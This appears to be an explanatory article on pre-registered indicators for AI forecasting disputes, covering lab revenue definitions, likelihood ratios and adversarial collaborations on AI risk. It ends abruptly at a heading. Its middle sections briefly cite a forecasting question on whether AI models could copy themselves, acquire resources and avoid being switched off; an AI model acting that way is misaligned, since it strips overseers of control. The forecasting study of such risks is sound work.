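# Pre-registered indicators of AI progress: using revenue, capital returns and capability thresholds to settle forecasting disagreements

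## What it means to name in advance the result that would change your mind

A pre-registered indicator of AI progress is a measurement, with a threshold and a date, that someone says in advance would change their view of how fast AI is advancing. It may be financial, such as the yearly sales of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic), or technical, such as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to compare models. People who disagree about AI mostly read the same news and draw opposite conclusions from it, and once a year's figures are in, either side can usually explain them in a way that fits its view. Naming the figure in advance makes this harder to do.

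In January 2026 three people with very different outlooks tried this in public. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Michael Burry, the investor who predicted the subprime mortgage crisis, debated AI in a shared document, which the newsletter platform Substack published as *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?* The moderator, Patrick McKenzie, asked which 2026 headline, technological or financial, would surprise them and make them revise their overall views on AI progress or valuation, and they gave six answers.

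| Who | Result | Number | Date | What the speaker said it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | The AI labs' cumulative 2026 revenue is below $40 billion or above $200 billion | Yes | End of 2026 | Things have slowed down or sped up significantly against expectation |
| Burry | Application-layer revenue reaches $500 billion or more, thanks to a crop of "killer apps" | Yes | None | Not stated |
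| Burry | Autonomous AI agents displace millions of jobs at the biggest companies | Loosely | None | A shock, though perhaps no help in seeing who has a durable advantage |
| Patel | Researchers solve continual learning | None | None | A huge gain in AI capabilities |
| Clark | Scaling "hits a wall" | None | None | Very significant consequences for research and for the AI economy |
| Clark | Distributed training becomes much more efficient, and some group pools enough computers to train a very powerful system | None | None | A frontier model no longer takes one vast company, which changes the politics of AI |

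Only Patel's revenue band has both a number and a date. Burry gave a number, $500 billion, but the year 2026 comes from McKenzie's question, and Burry did not say whether he meant a calendar year's sales or an annual pace, or whether reaching it in 2028 would still count. His figure is for application revenue, which is what end users pay for AI products, as opposed to what AI companies pay for chips, computing or access to models. He put that revenue at less than $100 billion at the time, so it would have to rise at least fivefold, and it may not be measurable. "Millions" of jobs is only a rough number, which could mean two million or nine million.

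Patel's other answer and both of Clark's include neither a number nor a date. Patel's concerns continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from its work, as an employee does. Patel recognised that "solved" was vague and tried to clarify it by saying that working with the model should feel like working with a skilled colleague who has been in the job for six months, not one in their first hour. The comparison helps explain the idea, but two honest people could try the same model and still disagree about whether it met that standard. One of Clark's answers concerns scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more data and computing power, but Clark did not say how small an improvement, over how long, would count as a wall. The other concerns distributed training, which spreads the training of one model over many scattered computers. Someone would still have to judge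 later whether a model trained this way was "very powerful".

McKenzie's question also treated being surprised and changing one's mind as the same thing. Burry said that mass job displacement by AI agents would be a shock, but it might still leave open which companies could profit from it, which is what an investor wants to know. Earlier, McKenzie had asked where the AI build-out stood in its investment cycle and what would change their minds about that. Burry replied at length on chip lifetimes, private credit and accounting, but did not name a result that would. Patel replied that application revenue so far was less informative than predictions about AI capabilities themselves, so Patel already discounted the figure that would sway Burry.

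### The parts of a usable indicator

A usable indicator has five parts: a quantity, a threshold, a date, a source for the figure, and a stated change of view. Patel's revenue band is the best of the six answers, but it fully specifies only the thresholds and the date. The quantity is ambiguous because "AI lab revenues" does not settle which companies count as labs. Patel also named no source, which matters because the best-known labs were private companies with no duty to publish accounts. Patel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, in something like 5 to 15 years, and indicated that a $201 billion year would shorten that estimate but not by how much.

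A forecaster's complete commitment might read: "If OpenAI and Anthropic together book more than $200 billion of revenue for the calendar year 2026, according to their annual accounts, I will cut my central estimate for AGI from ten years to six." People can dispute any part of that sentence before the result is known. Afterwards, the only remaining step is resolution, which means deciding from the stated sources and rules whether the figure crossed the threshold.

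Financial indicators need care because companies and journalists use "revenue" for several different sums. Recognised revenue is sales booked for a completed period under accounting rules. Under the international standard IFRS 15 (IFRS Foundation, 2014), a company books revenue as it transfers the promised goods or services to the customer, in the amount it expects to be entitled to. If a customer pays for a year's subscription on 1 December, the company books eleven-twelfths of the payment as revenue the following year.

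A run rate, or annualised revenue, is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, usually by multiplying the latest month by twelve (Willison, 2026). Anthropic reportedly uses a slightly different method. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes, which relies on an unnamed source, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. Both methods project what a year's revenue would be if the latest few weeks repeated themselves, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it has earned in any year so far.

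A company's run rate and its reported revenue can differ enough to change who wins a bet. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* cites a source who said Anthropic told investors that its run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Its preliminary revenue for the second quarter was a little over $11.5 billion, or about $46 billion a year. The run rate implies sales of about $5.4 billion in July, compared with a monthly average of about $3.8 billion in the second quarter. If two people had bet that spring on whether Anthropic would be "a $50 billion-a-year company" by August, both could have claimed to have won, one using the run rate and the other using the second-quarter revenue.

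Sales through a partner raise a separate difficulty. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The lab's gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $80. IFRS 15 excludes amounts collected on behalf of third parties from the price a company may count, according to the summary in IAS Plus' *IFRS 15*. Whether the cloud company's $20 is such an amount depends on who the lab is selling to, the customer or the cloud company, and two labs with identical customers can reach different answers.

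Some indicators measure spending and profit instead of sales. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Return on invested capital (ROIC) is after-tax operating profit divided by the capital put into the business, and Burry ranked it above every other measure. The recurring problem with technical indicators is saturation, when scores on a benchmark are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. Clark said in the January discussion that researchers keep building tasks they believe measure true intelligence, and that AI systems quickly master these tasks but still make errors any person would find bizarre.

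### Where the practice comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic argument for deciding in advance what result would refute a theory. In Vienna after the First World War, Popper compared Einstein's physics with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which the physics of the day made very unlikely, and a failed test in 1919 would have refuted it. Psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour, which Popper saw as the weakness of their theory. He concluded that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*). One of Burry's remarks in January 2026 has the same weakness. Burry argued that either Nvidia's chips last five or six years and customers need fewer of them, or they last two or three and the earnings of the big data-centre owners collapse.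 Either outcome is bad for somebody in the AI boom, so however long the chips last, the result cannot count for much against Burry's pessimism.

Popper's logic fits AI forecasts only in part, because it works best for universal laws, which a single counter-example contradicts. Someone who expects AGI in 5 to 15 years would consider a year of only $39 billion in lab revenue less likely, but not impossible. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is on one view than on the other, measures how strongly such a year favours one side. If a sceptic gave it a 40 per cent chance and an optimist gave it 10 per cent, it would favour the sceptic four to one, and the optimist could reasonably move some way towards the sceptic and still be an optimist. A crux is a question whose answer would bring the two noticeably closer.

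Popper also conceded that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, since the measurement may be wrong. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the observation. Popper compared that decision to a jury's verdict, which the jurors reach under agreed rules and a court may later overturn. Resolving an indicator requires the same kind of decision.

Pre-registration made the principle a routine part of research. A researcher posts the hypothesis and analysis plan to a public registry before seeing any results. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) separates prediction, where new data can prove an idea wrong, from postdiction, where the researcher builds an explanation around existing data. Vague predictions blur the two. In one example, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes,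 finds that one improved, and decides that this was the one that mattered. A forecast that AI will "transform the economy" has the same problem, because the forecaster can later choose from many more than five outcomes.

Medicine offers some evidence that committing to an outcome in advance makes a difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none had registered in advance, and 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all had registered, and 2 reported such a benefit. This comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop, and good new heart drugs may have become scarcer in the same years. But 12 of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some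 other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, the later results might have looked much like the earlier ones.

Pre-registration probably does not make people more honest with themselves. Nosek and colleagues expected it to guard against hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew it all along. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports the first direct test, by Hartmut Blank and others in 2026. Among 351 researchers presenting conference posters, those who had pre-registered found their results neither more nor less expected than those who had not (the correlation was −0.01). On that evidence, the value of pre-registration lies in the written record, which other people can compare with the outcome. The record has to cover both the prediction and the analysis plan. A reply to Nosek and colleagues, *The preregistration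 revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that registering a prediction clarifies the hypothesis, while registering an analysis plan clarifies how the researcher will produce the evidence. Patel registered a prediction, "above $200 billion", but not an analysis plan specifying which labs count, whose accounts to use, and whether revenue is gross or net.

In an adversarial collaboration, two scholars who disagree identify the exact point of dispute, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together and publish whatever they find. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists these steps and credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the method. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes a discouraging first experience of it, with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, as his rival. He would design an experiment,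 get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it did not contradict her theory. When she tested his theory in the same way, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because reasoning backward from an unwelcome result to a slightly amended theory is much easier than reasoning forward from the theory to that result. People therefore agree in advance that a test is fair, then sincerely come to believe that it was not once they see the result.

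*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". None said the results favoured the other side. Most rated the research above their usual work, and nearly all would do it again. The respondents had all finished or nearly finished a project and were willing to talk about it, so the survey may well make the method look better than it is.

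Adversarial collaborations offer two practical lessons for AI forecasting. First, Kahneman's later protocol had both sides accept beforehand that the first study would be inconclusive, and let each propose another, so that the losing side's new ideas would be tested rather than used as excuses. Second, a threshold can be useful even if it is somewhat arbitrary, as the $200 billion threshold is. In *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, an adversarial collaboration on university students' support for restricting speakers, one side registered 20 per cent as the level that would count as a problem, a figure the paper calls "somewhat arbitrary".

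### Bets, survey forecasts and personal commitments

The same indicator can serve different purposes as a bet, a survey question or a promise to oneself. A bet requires two people who disagree, a stake and odds. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even if the event has a one-in-four chance, so accepting those terms for the sake of the money implies a probability of at least that. Because one of them will lose, both have a reason to challenge loose wording before they sign. But the bet doesn't oblige the loser to change their mind, since they can pay and put the loss down to bad luck.

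In a survey forecast, an organiser writes a question and the rules for resolving it, and many people each answer with a probability or a range. This requires no opponent and no money. The answers show how widely opinions vary and, over enough questions, whose probabilities deserve trust. But the respondents did not choose the question, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about lab revenue without ever having thought it had much to do with the arrival of AGI.

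Of these arrangements, only a personal commitment includes a promise to change one's view, and it is the hardest to enforce. Patel gave the 5-to-15-year estimate in January 2026 and added that if progress departed significantly from that trend in either direction, "I'll update." Patel alone decides what "significantly" means, so nobody else can tell whether the condition has been met. The revenue band is a better commitment because anyone with the accounts could check it. Adding a bet would improve it further, provided each party also wrote down beforehand what they would believe if they lost.

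## Finding a measurement on which the two sides expect different results

An indicator with a precise quantity, threshold, date and source still can't settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same result. Most candidate indicators have this problem, because two people who disagree about what AI will be doing in 2035 have usually seen the same charts of benchmark scores, chip sales and company revenue, and both extrapolate the same trends to predict next year.

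The likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave a result divided by the probability the other side gave it, determines how far that result should shift an observer's confidence. Suppose an observer thinks an optimist and a sceptic are equally likely to be the one who understands AI better. The optimist gives some result a 60 per cent chance and the sceptic gives it 20 per cent. If it happens, it favours the optimist three to one, and the observer's confidence in the optimist rises from 50 to 75 per cent (60 divided by the sum of 60 and 20). If it doesn't happen, that confidence falls to 33 per cent, because the optimist gave that outcome 40 per cent and the sceptic gave it 80. If the two forecasts were instead 55 and 50 per cent, the observer's confidence would move only to about 52 per cent if the result happened and 47 per cent if it didn't. It would take about twelve such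 results, independent of one another and all going the optimist's way, to match the single result in the first case.

A high ratio is not enough either. If the optimist gives an event 9 per cent and the sceptic 0.2 per cent, the event would favour the optimist 45 to one if it happened. But it probably won't happen, in which case an undecided observer's confidence in the optimist falls only from 50 to 48 per cent. In all three cases, the observer can expect to move, on average, by half the difference between the two forecasts, which is 20 percentage points for the first pair, 2.5 for the second and 4.4 for the rare event.

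By the same reasoning, a threshold for a quantity such as revenue should be set where the two sides differ most on the probability of exceeding it. Patel's band for 2026 lab revenue, from $40 billion to $200 billion, is so wide that a moderate optimist and a moderate sceptic might each have put 90 per cent on a figure inside it. A result within the band would then not settle their disagreement.

Even people in different professions often agree about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. On average, economists gave a 61 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would be moderate or rapid, AI experts 62, superforecasters 55 and the public 59.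 Even "moderate" progress meant systems that could finish five-day coding tasks and run semi-autonomous laboratories. A capability milestone of that kind could not be used to distinguish an economist's outlook from an AI expert's. The experts disagreed about the economy mostly because they expected highly capable AI to affect it differently, and much less because they expected such AI at different times.

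### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for measurements that would bring two opposed camps closer together. The same institute ran the search in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people who were worried about AI, mainly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. They disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance at 0.1 per cent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent.

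The sceptics first read up on the case for concern. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the staff turned 33 of them into questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these questions, and about an hour on each of four questions chosen by the staff. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened. From these answers, the researchers worked out how likely each person would think a catastrophe was if the event did not happen.

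The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median estimate was 0.12 per cent among sceptics and 20 per cent among concerned participants. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

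To rank the questions, the researchers calculated how far apart two people's forecasts would be, on average, once they knew the answer to each question. They called this the value of discrimination and illustrated it with an ideal case. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40 per cent. Both think extinction is 90 per cent likely if AI produces transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent likely otherwise. They disagree only about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1 per cent and Bob at 44 per cent. Because they agree on what either result would mean for the risk of extinction, they will almost agree on that risk by 2030, whether or not the growth happens.

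None of the real questions came close to this. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant gave this a 25 per cent chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1 per cent. In the median of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant, the two would close about 5 per cent of their disagreement.

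That pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, started 22.7 percentage points apart, with Blake at 0.2 per cent and Yael at 22.9. If METR found the abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR did not find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 per cent chance of a positive finding, so the gap would shrink by a little over one point on average. The question reduces disagreement mainly because METR will probably not find the abilities, and the worried side would then lower its forecast slightly.

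Each camp's most informative question by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics these people were superforecasters, and for the concerned group they were leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Most sceptics would ignore a change of mind among the alignment researchers. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the expected effect of learning the answer to that question was to widen their disagreement by about 10 per cent. Whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year from 2023 to 2030 made no difference to the median person in either camp. Many participants saw little connection between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that the economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s without AI.

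Arithmetic also limits how far a sceptic can expect to move. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of ending up above 1 per cent. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the institute's shorter account of the project, suggests that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would greatly reduce their disagreement, since otherwise they would already disagree less. The case of Alice and Bob shows that this need not be true, but it is plausible for people who have already argued for weeks.

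For disputes about the speed of AI progress, these results are probably too discouraging. The participants were trying to connect events before 2030 with an outcome by 2100, whereas lab revenue next year and AGI within a decade are much closer together in time. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed so strongly, and with only 22 of them, the ranking of most questions could easily have been different.

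### Conditional trees

The institute also tried interviewing experts one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that turns an expert's reasoning into a chain of events, each of which makes the final outcome more or less likely. The method's main steps were:

1. An interviewer asks for the probability of the final outcome. In this study it was that AI would cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100.
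2. The expert names an event, at least 10 per cent likely, that would change that estimate considerably, and gives a new estimate assuming it has happened. The expert usually does this for three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070.
3. Question writers turn each event into a question with rules for resolving it. They look for ways in which the answer could be "yes" without the expert's concern having come true, and adjust thresholds that make either answer almost certain.
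4. Forecasters spend about a minute on each question, which gives the researchers a shortlist.
5. Forecasters spend about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and the researchers rank the questions by value of information.

Value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from an answer. If p is the person's present estimate of the final outcome and q is the estimate after learning the answer, the size of the change is

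D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The value of information is the average of D over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. For example, someone might put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance of a warning sign at 35 per cent. They would raise their estimate of the risk to 28 per cent if the sign appeared and lower it to 15.7 per cent if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, this question scores 0.0045. The maximum, for a question that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen, is about 0.217. The warning sign therefore scores roughly 2 per cent of the maximum, which is good by the standards of the adversarial collaboration.

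The interviews, with 21 experts and three superforecasters, produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters compared some of these with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, so popularity on a forecasting site is a poor guide to choosing an indicator. The ranking of the interview questions among themselves is much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would cut large numbers of people off from things such as their money, the vote or the internet. It scored 3.55 per cent of the maximum among superforecasters, largely because one of the eight would have raised their risk estimate a hundredfold.

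One question asked whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, would double every two years before 2030. It ranked second among the superforecasters' 2030 questions, at 1.68 per cent of the maximum, and fourth among the experts', at 0.64 per cent. The superforecasters, who were far less worried about AI than the experts, gave this growth a 33 per cent chance on average, and the experts gave it 17 per cent. If revenue did grow that fast, the result would favour the superforecasters' forecast by about two to one, but it would also give them reason to worry more, and on average they would multiply their risk estimates by 2.5. Only seven superforecasters and five experts answered, so the difference between their forecasts could be due to chance. Still, it shows why each side has to write down both its forecast and what it would conclude from the result, because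 an observer who assumed that the worried side expected faster revenue growth would have scored the result the wrong way round.

Seven superforecasters also considered all sixteen combinations of answers to four of the best questions. Their average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four warning signs appeared, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. A set of indicators can thus change people's estimates much more than any single indicator, although it is also much less likely that every sign in the set will appear. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the four most informative questions and the question about extinction to public forecasts.

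The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which had prompted the adversarial collaboration, produced the first results on whether near-term accuracy is related to long-term views. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four AI measures, including gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and subject experts 24.6 per cent. This favours the experts by about 2.5 to one on the pace of AI. But across all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, people's accuracy had practically no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Winning on an indicator is evidence about what it measures, and the winner needs a further argument to support a larger claim.

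### Three disagreements that are hard to test

In 2021 two researchers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried to find bets on how abruptly AI would advance. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy quickly but visibly, and had suggested testing this by whether world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky thought that AI could go from modest economic effects to overwhelming power with little warning. These views differ most about the period just before AI becomes that powerful, when a bet would be of little use. For the next few years, both men could expect progress to follow existing trends most of the time. Yudkowsky expected surprises but could not predict which measure would jump, and Christiano's view allowed for an occasional jump. They did eventually agree on a bet about the International Mathematical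 Olympiad.

Two forecasters who disagree only slightly about each measure can bet on a whole set of measures. Suppose one gives each of twenty benchmarks a 10 per cent chance of a sudden jump next year, and the other gives each 5 per cent. A jump on any one benchmark favours the first forecaster only two to one. If the benchmarks are independent, the first forecaster should give a 32 per cent chance to three or more jumps and the second less than 8 per cent, so that outcome would favour the first by more than four to one. But if a single new model could raise all twenty scores at once, the set would distinguish between the forecasts little better than one benchmark.

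Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil could predict the same score on every benchmark and still disagree about what the scores mean. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects full automation to take much longer. The timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* estimated when models would master a set of machine-learning research tasks, then added time for the ways real research differs from those tasks, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. Erdil thinks the forecast leaves out much more, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back even if AI wrote all the code.

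Lifland and Erdil assign the same probability to a given benchmark score, so the score has a likelihood ratio of one and cannot favour either forecast. The indicator has to measure what happens after models master the benchmark. Lifland and Erdil could ask whether, within two years of that point, AI will do most of the research at a leading lab without help. If Lifland said 50 per cent and Erdil 5 (both figures are invented), a "yes" would favour Lifland ten to one and a "no" would favour Erdil almost two to one. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests finding such questions by putting one's own probabilities into the structure of another person's model. Erdil could estimate how long it will take to close each gap Lifland listed. The gap on which their estimates differ most is the best place to look for an indicator.

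*AI 2027* predicts faster and less familiar change than *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In November 2025 people from both sides compared their expectations in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, the signatories expect existing benchmarks to saturate by 2028, but agree that high scores do not amount to automating real work. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, unless a very strong form of AGI arrives first. Saturated benchmarks and embarrassing mistakes are among the things people most often cite in arguments about AI, but neither would count for or against either side.

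The statement leaves two observable differences. In the version on *Asterisk* magazine's website, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual economic growth, year after year, as with earlier technologies. So one indicator would measure how fast AI improves once it does most of the research, and another whether economic growth moves outside its usual range.

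Timing is the main problem with using a self-improvement loop as the test. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the *AI 2027* side, expects AI to enter such a loop in the next 2 to 10 years, or between 2027 and 2035 counting from 2025. Suppose the *AI 2027* side gave the loop a 30 per cent chance of starting by the end of 2028, and Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 2 per cent. If no loop had started by then, the result would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by only 1.4 to one. If one had, it would favour the *AI 2027* side by 15 to one.

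### Drawing up a shortlist

Two people who want a test can start by listing ten or twenty candidate measurements, each with a threshold, a date and a source. Each person then privately writes down the probability that each threshold will be met by its date, and what they would conclude if it is or isn't. For each candidate, they divide the higher probability by the lower, do the same with the probabilities that the threshold won't be met, and rank the list by these ratios. Finally, they remove candidates that would change neither person's mind and those that would resolve too late for any decision that depends on the answer.

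The median forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023 show how this works. The ratios in the table are calculated from those medians.

| Event | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not | Whose median risk estimate depends on the answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade being switched off | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 for the concerned | 1.3 to 1 for the sceptics | Both groups' | 2030 |
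| World or regional economy aside, AI-era growth exceeds 15% in a single year | 43% | 2% | 21.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.7 to 1 for the sceptics | Both groups' | 2070 |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for the concerned | 4.5 to 1 for the sceptics | Neither group's | 2030 |
| The computing power needed to match the best performance in a major AI field falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 7.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptics | Both groups' | 2030 |
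| US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 for the concerned | 1.2 to 1 for the sceptics | Neither group's | 2030 |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 5% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | The concerned group's only | 2030 |

The question about compulsory testing has high ratios whichever way it resolves, so it would be a good test of which group better understands American politics. But neither result would change either group's median estimate of the risk, so the question is unsuitable here. The question about 4 per cent growth is unsuitable for the same reason. The alignment question doesn't work because the two groups gave the same forecast, and the question about 15 per cent growth resolves in 2070, too late to inform decisions about AI now.

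That leaves the evaluators' finding and the sudden fall in computing needs. Both groups thought neither was likely, so the sceptics gain very little if neither happens. Before relying on this list, the two camps would need to add events that one side thinks probable and the other doubts, with deadlines a year or two away so that they can replace a question that turns out badly.

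## Defining frontier-lab revenue so that it resolves

Frontier-lab revenue grows fast enough for two people who disagree to test their views against it within a year or two, provided they can agree on what the revenue was. On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, several news organisations put it at about $50 billion. Both figures were for September, but sales through partners were treated differently in each.

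A bet made in the summer that OpenAI's run rate would pass $60 billion in September would have won if settled on 29 September but lost if settled on 8 October.

### Which companies count

The simplest list of labs is OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, these two make up most of the frontier AI market. Every other company that mainly develops models, including the Chinese labs, Mistral, and xAI before SpaceX bought it, had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. Leaving out ten companies of that size would lower the total by less than $10 billion.

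The argument for a longer list is that a two-company total depends on market share as well as demand for AI. If many businesses switched from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, the total would fall even if customers spent as much on AI as before. But Google's AI revenue is hard to isolate. Google sells Gemini through cloud contracts, subscriptions and bundles with other products, so someone has to decide how much of each price to attribute to the model. Google also resells Claude to its cloud customers. If Anthropic counts a customer's whole payment as revenue and Google counts its commission on the same payment, adding their revenues counts the commission twice.

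The widest possible list of companies could give almost twice the total of a list with only OpenAI and Anthropic. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI market had a run rate of around $175 billion in June 2026, with double counting removed. OpenAI and Anthropic probably accounted for about $90 billion of that, since You and Bye put their combined run rate at around $55 billion at the end of March and $105 billion in August. The two sides should name every company on their list and say how they will count its revenue after a takeover. xAI, for example, is now part of SpaceX, which also earns revenue from rocket launches.

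### Run rate or recognised revenue

A run rate is useful because it is recent. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its recognised revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The run rate better indicated how much customers were paying for Claude by that December, because the annual figure included months when the company was much smaller.

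However, accounting rules don't define a run rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that companies sometimes annualise recent bookings, which are orders that customers have placed but may not have used yet, instead of revenue. Run rates also vary with the length of the month. If a company with steady daily sales multiplies each month's sales by twelve, its January run rate will be 11 per cent higher than its February one, because January has 31 days and February usually has 28. Anthropic avoids this problem by multiplying 28 days of sales by 13, a method Evans (2026) also describes, and every 28-day period has the same number of weekends.

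Companies can also choose when to announce a run rate. Anthropic announced run rates of $14 billion when it raised money in February 2026 and above $47 billion when it raised more in May. Evans said soon afterwards that OpenAI had not given a public number recently. A bet on the sum of "the latest announced run rates" might therefore combine figures announced months apart.

For OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the choice between run rate and recognised revenue could change the 2026 figure by a factor of almost two. Anthropic was heading for a run rate of $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Reuters' sources in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach $70 billion by then. The two forecasts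 total $170 billion, but the companies' recognised revenue for 2026 will probably be about $90 billion.

### Calendar year or trailing period

For companies whose financial year ends in December, auditors check the revenue figure for the calendar year. Using the calendar year also prevents either side from picking a flattering period afterwards. The drawback is that the audited figure for 2026 will not appear until 2027, when sales from early 2026 will be about a year old.

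The sum of the latest four quarters is more flexible, because people can check it at the end of any quarter. It also lets forecasters ask, for example, when revenue over four consecutive quarters will first exceed $100 billion. But companies' quarterly accounts are usually unaudited, and the total still lags well behind current sales when a company is growing this fast.

Anthropic's results show how much the period matters. Its revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.555 billion in the second, according to Rijo. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The table's end-of-October run rate is an estimate from *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

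| Anthropic's "annual revenue", as of early November 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| Four quarters to 30 September 2026 | $35 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $68 billion |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | $80 billion |

The highest figure is about 17 times the lowest. For a company growing at 5 per cent a year, all four figures would be nearly the same, which may be why people are used to talking about annual revenue without specifying which kind.

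### Gross or net

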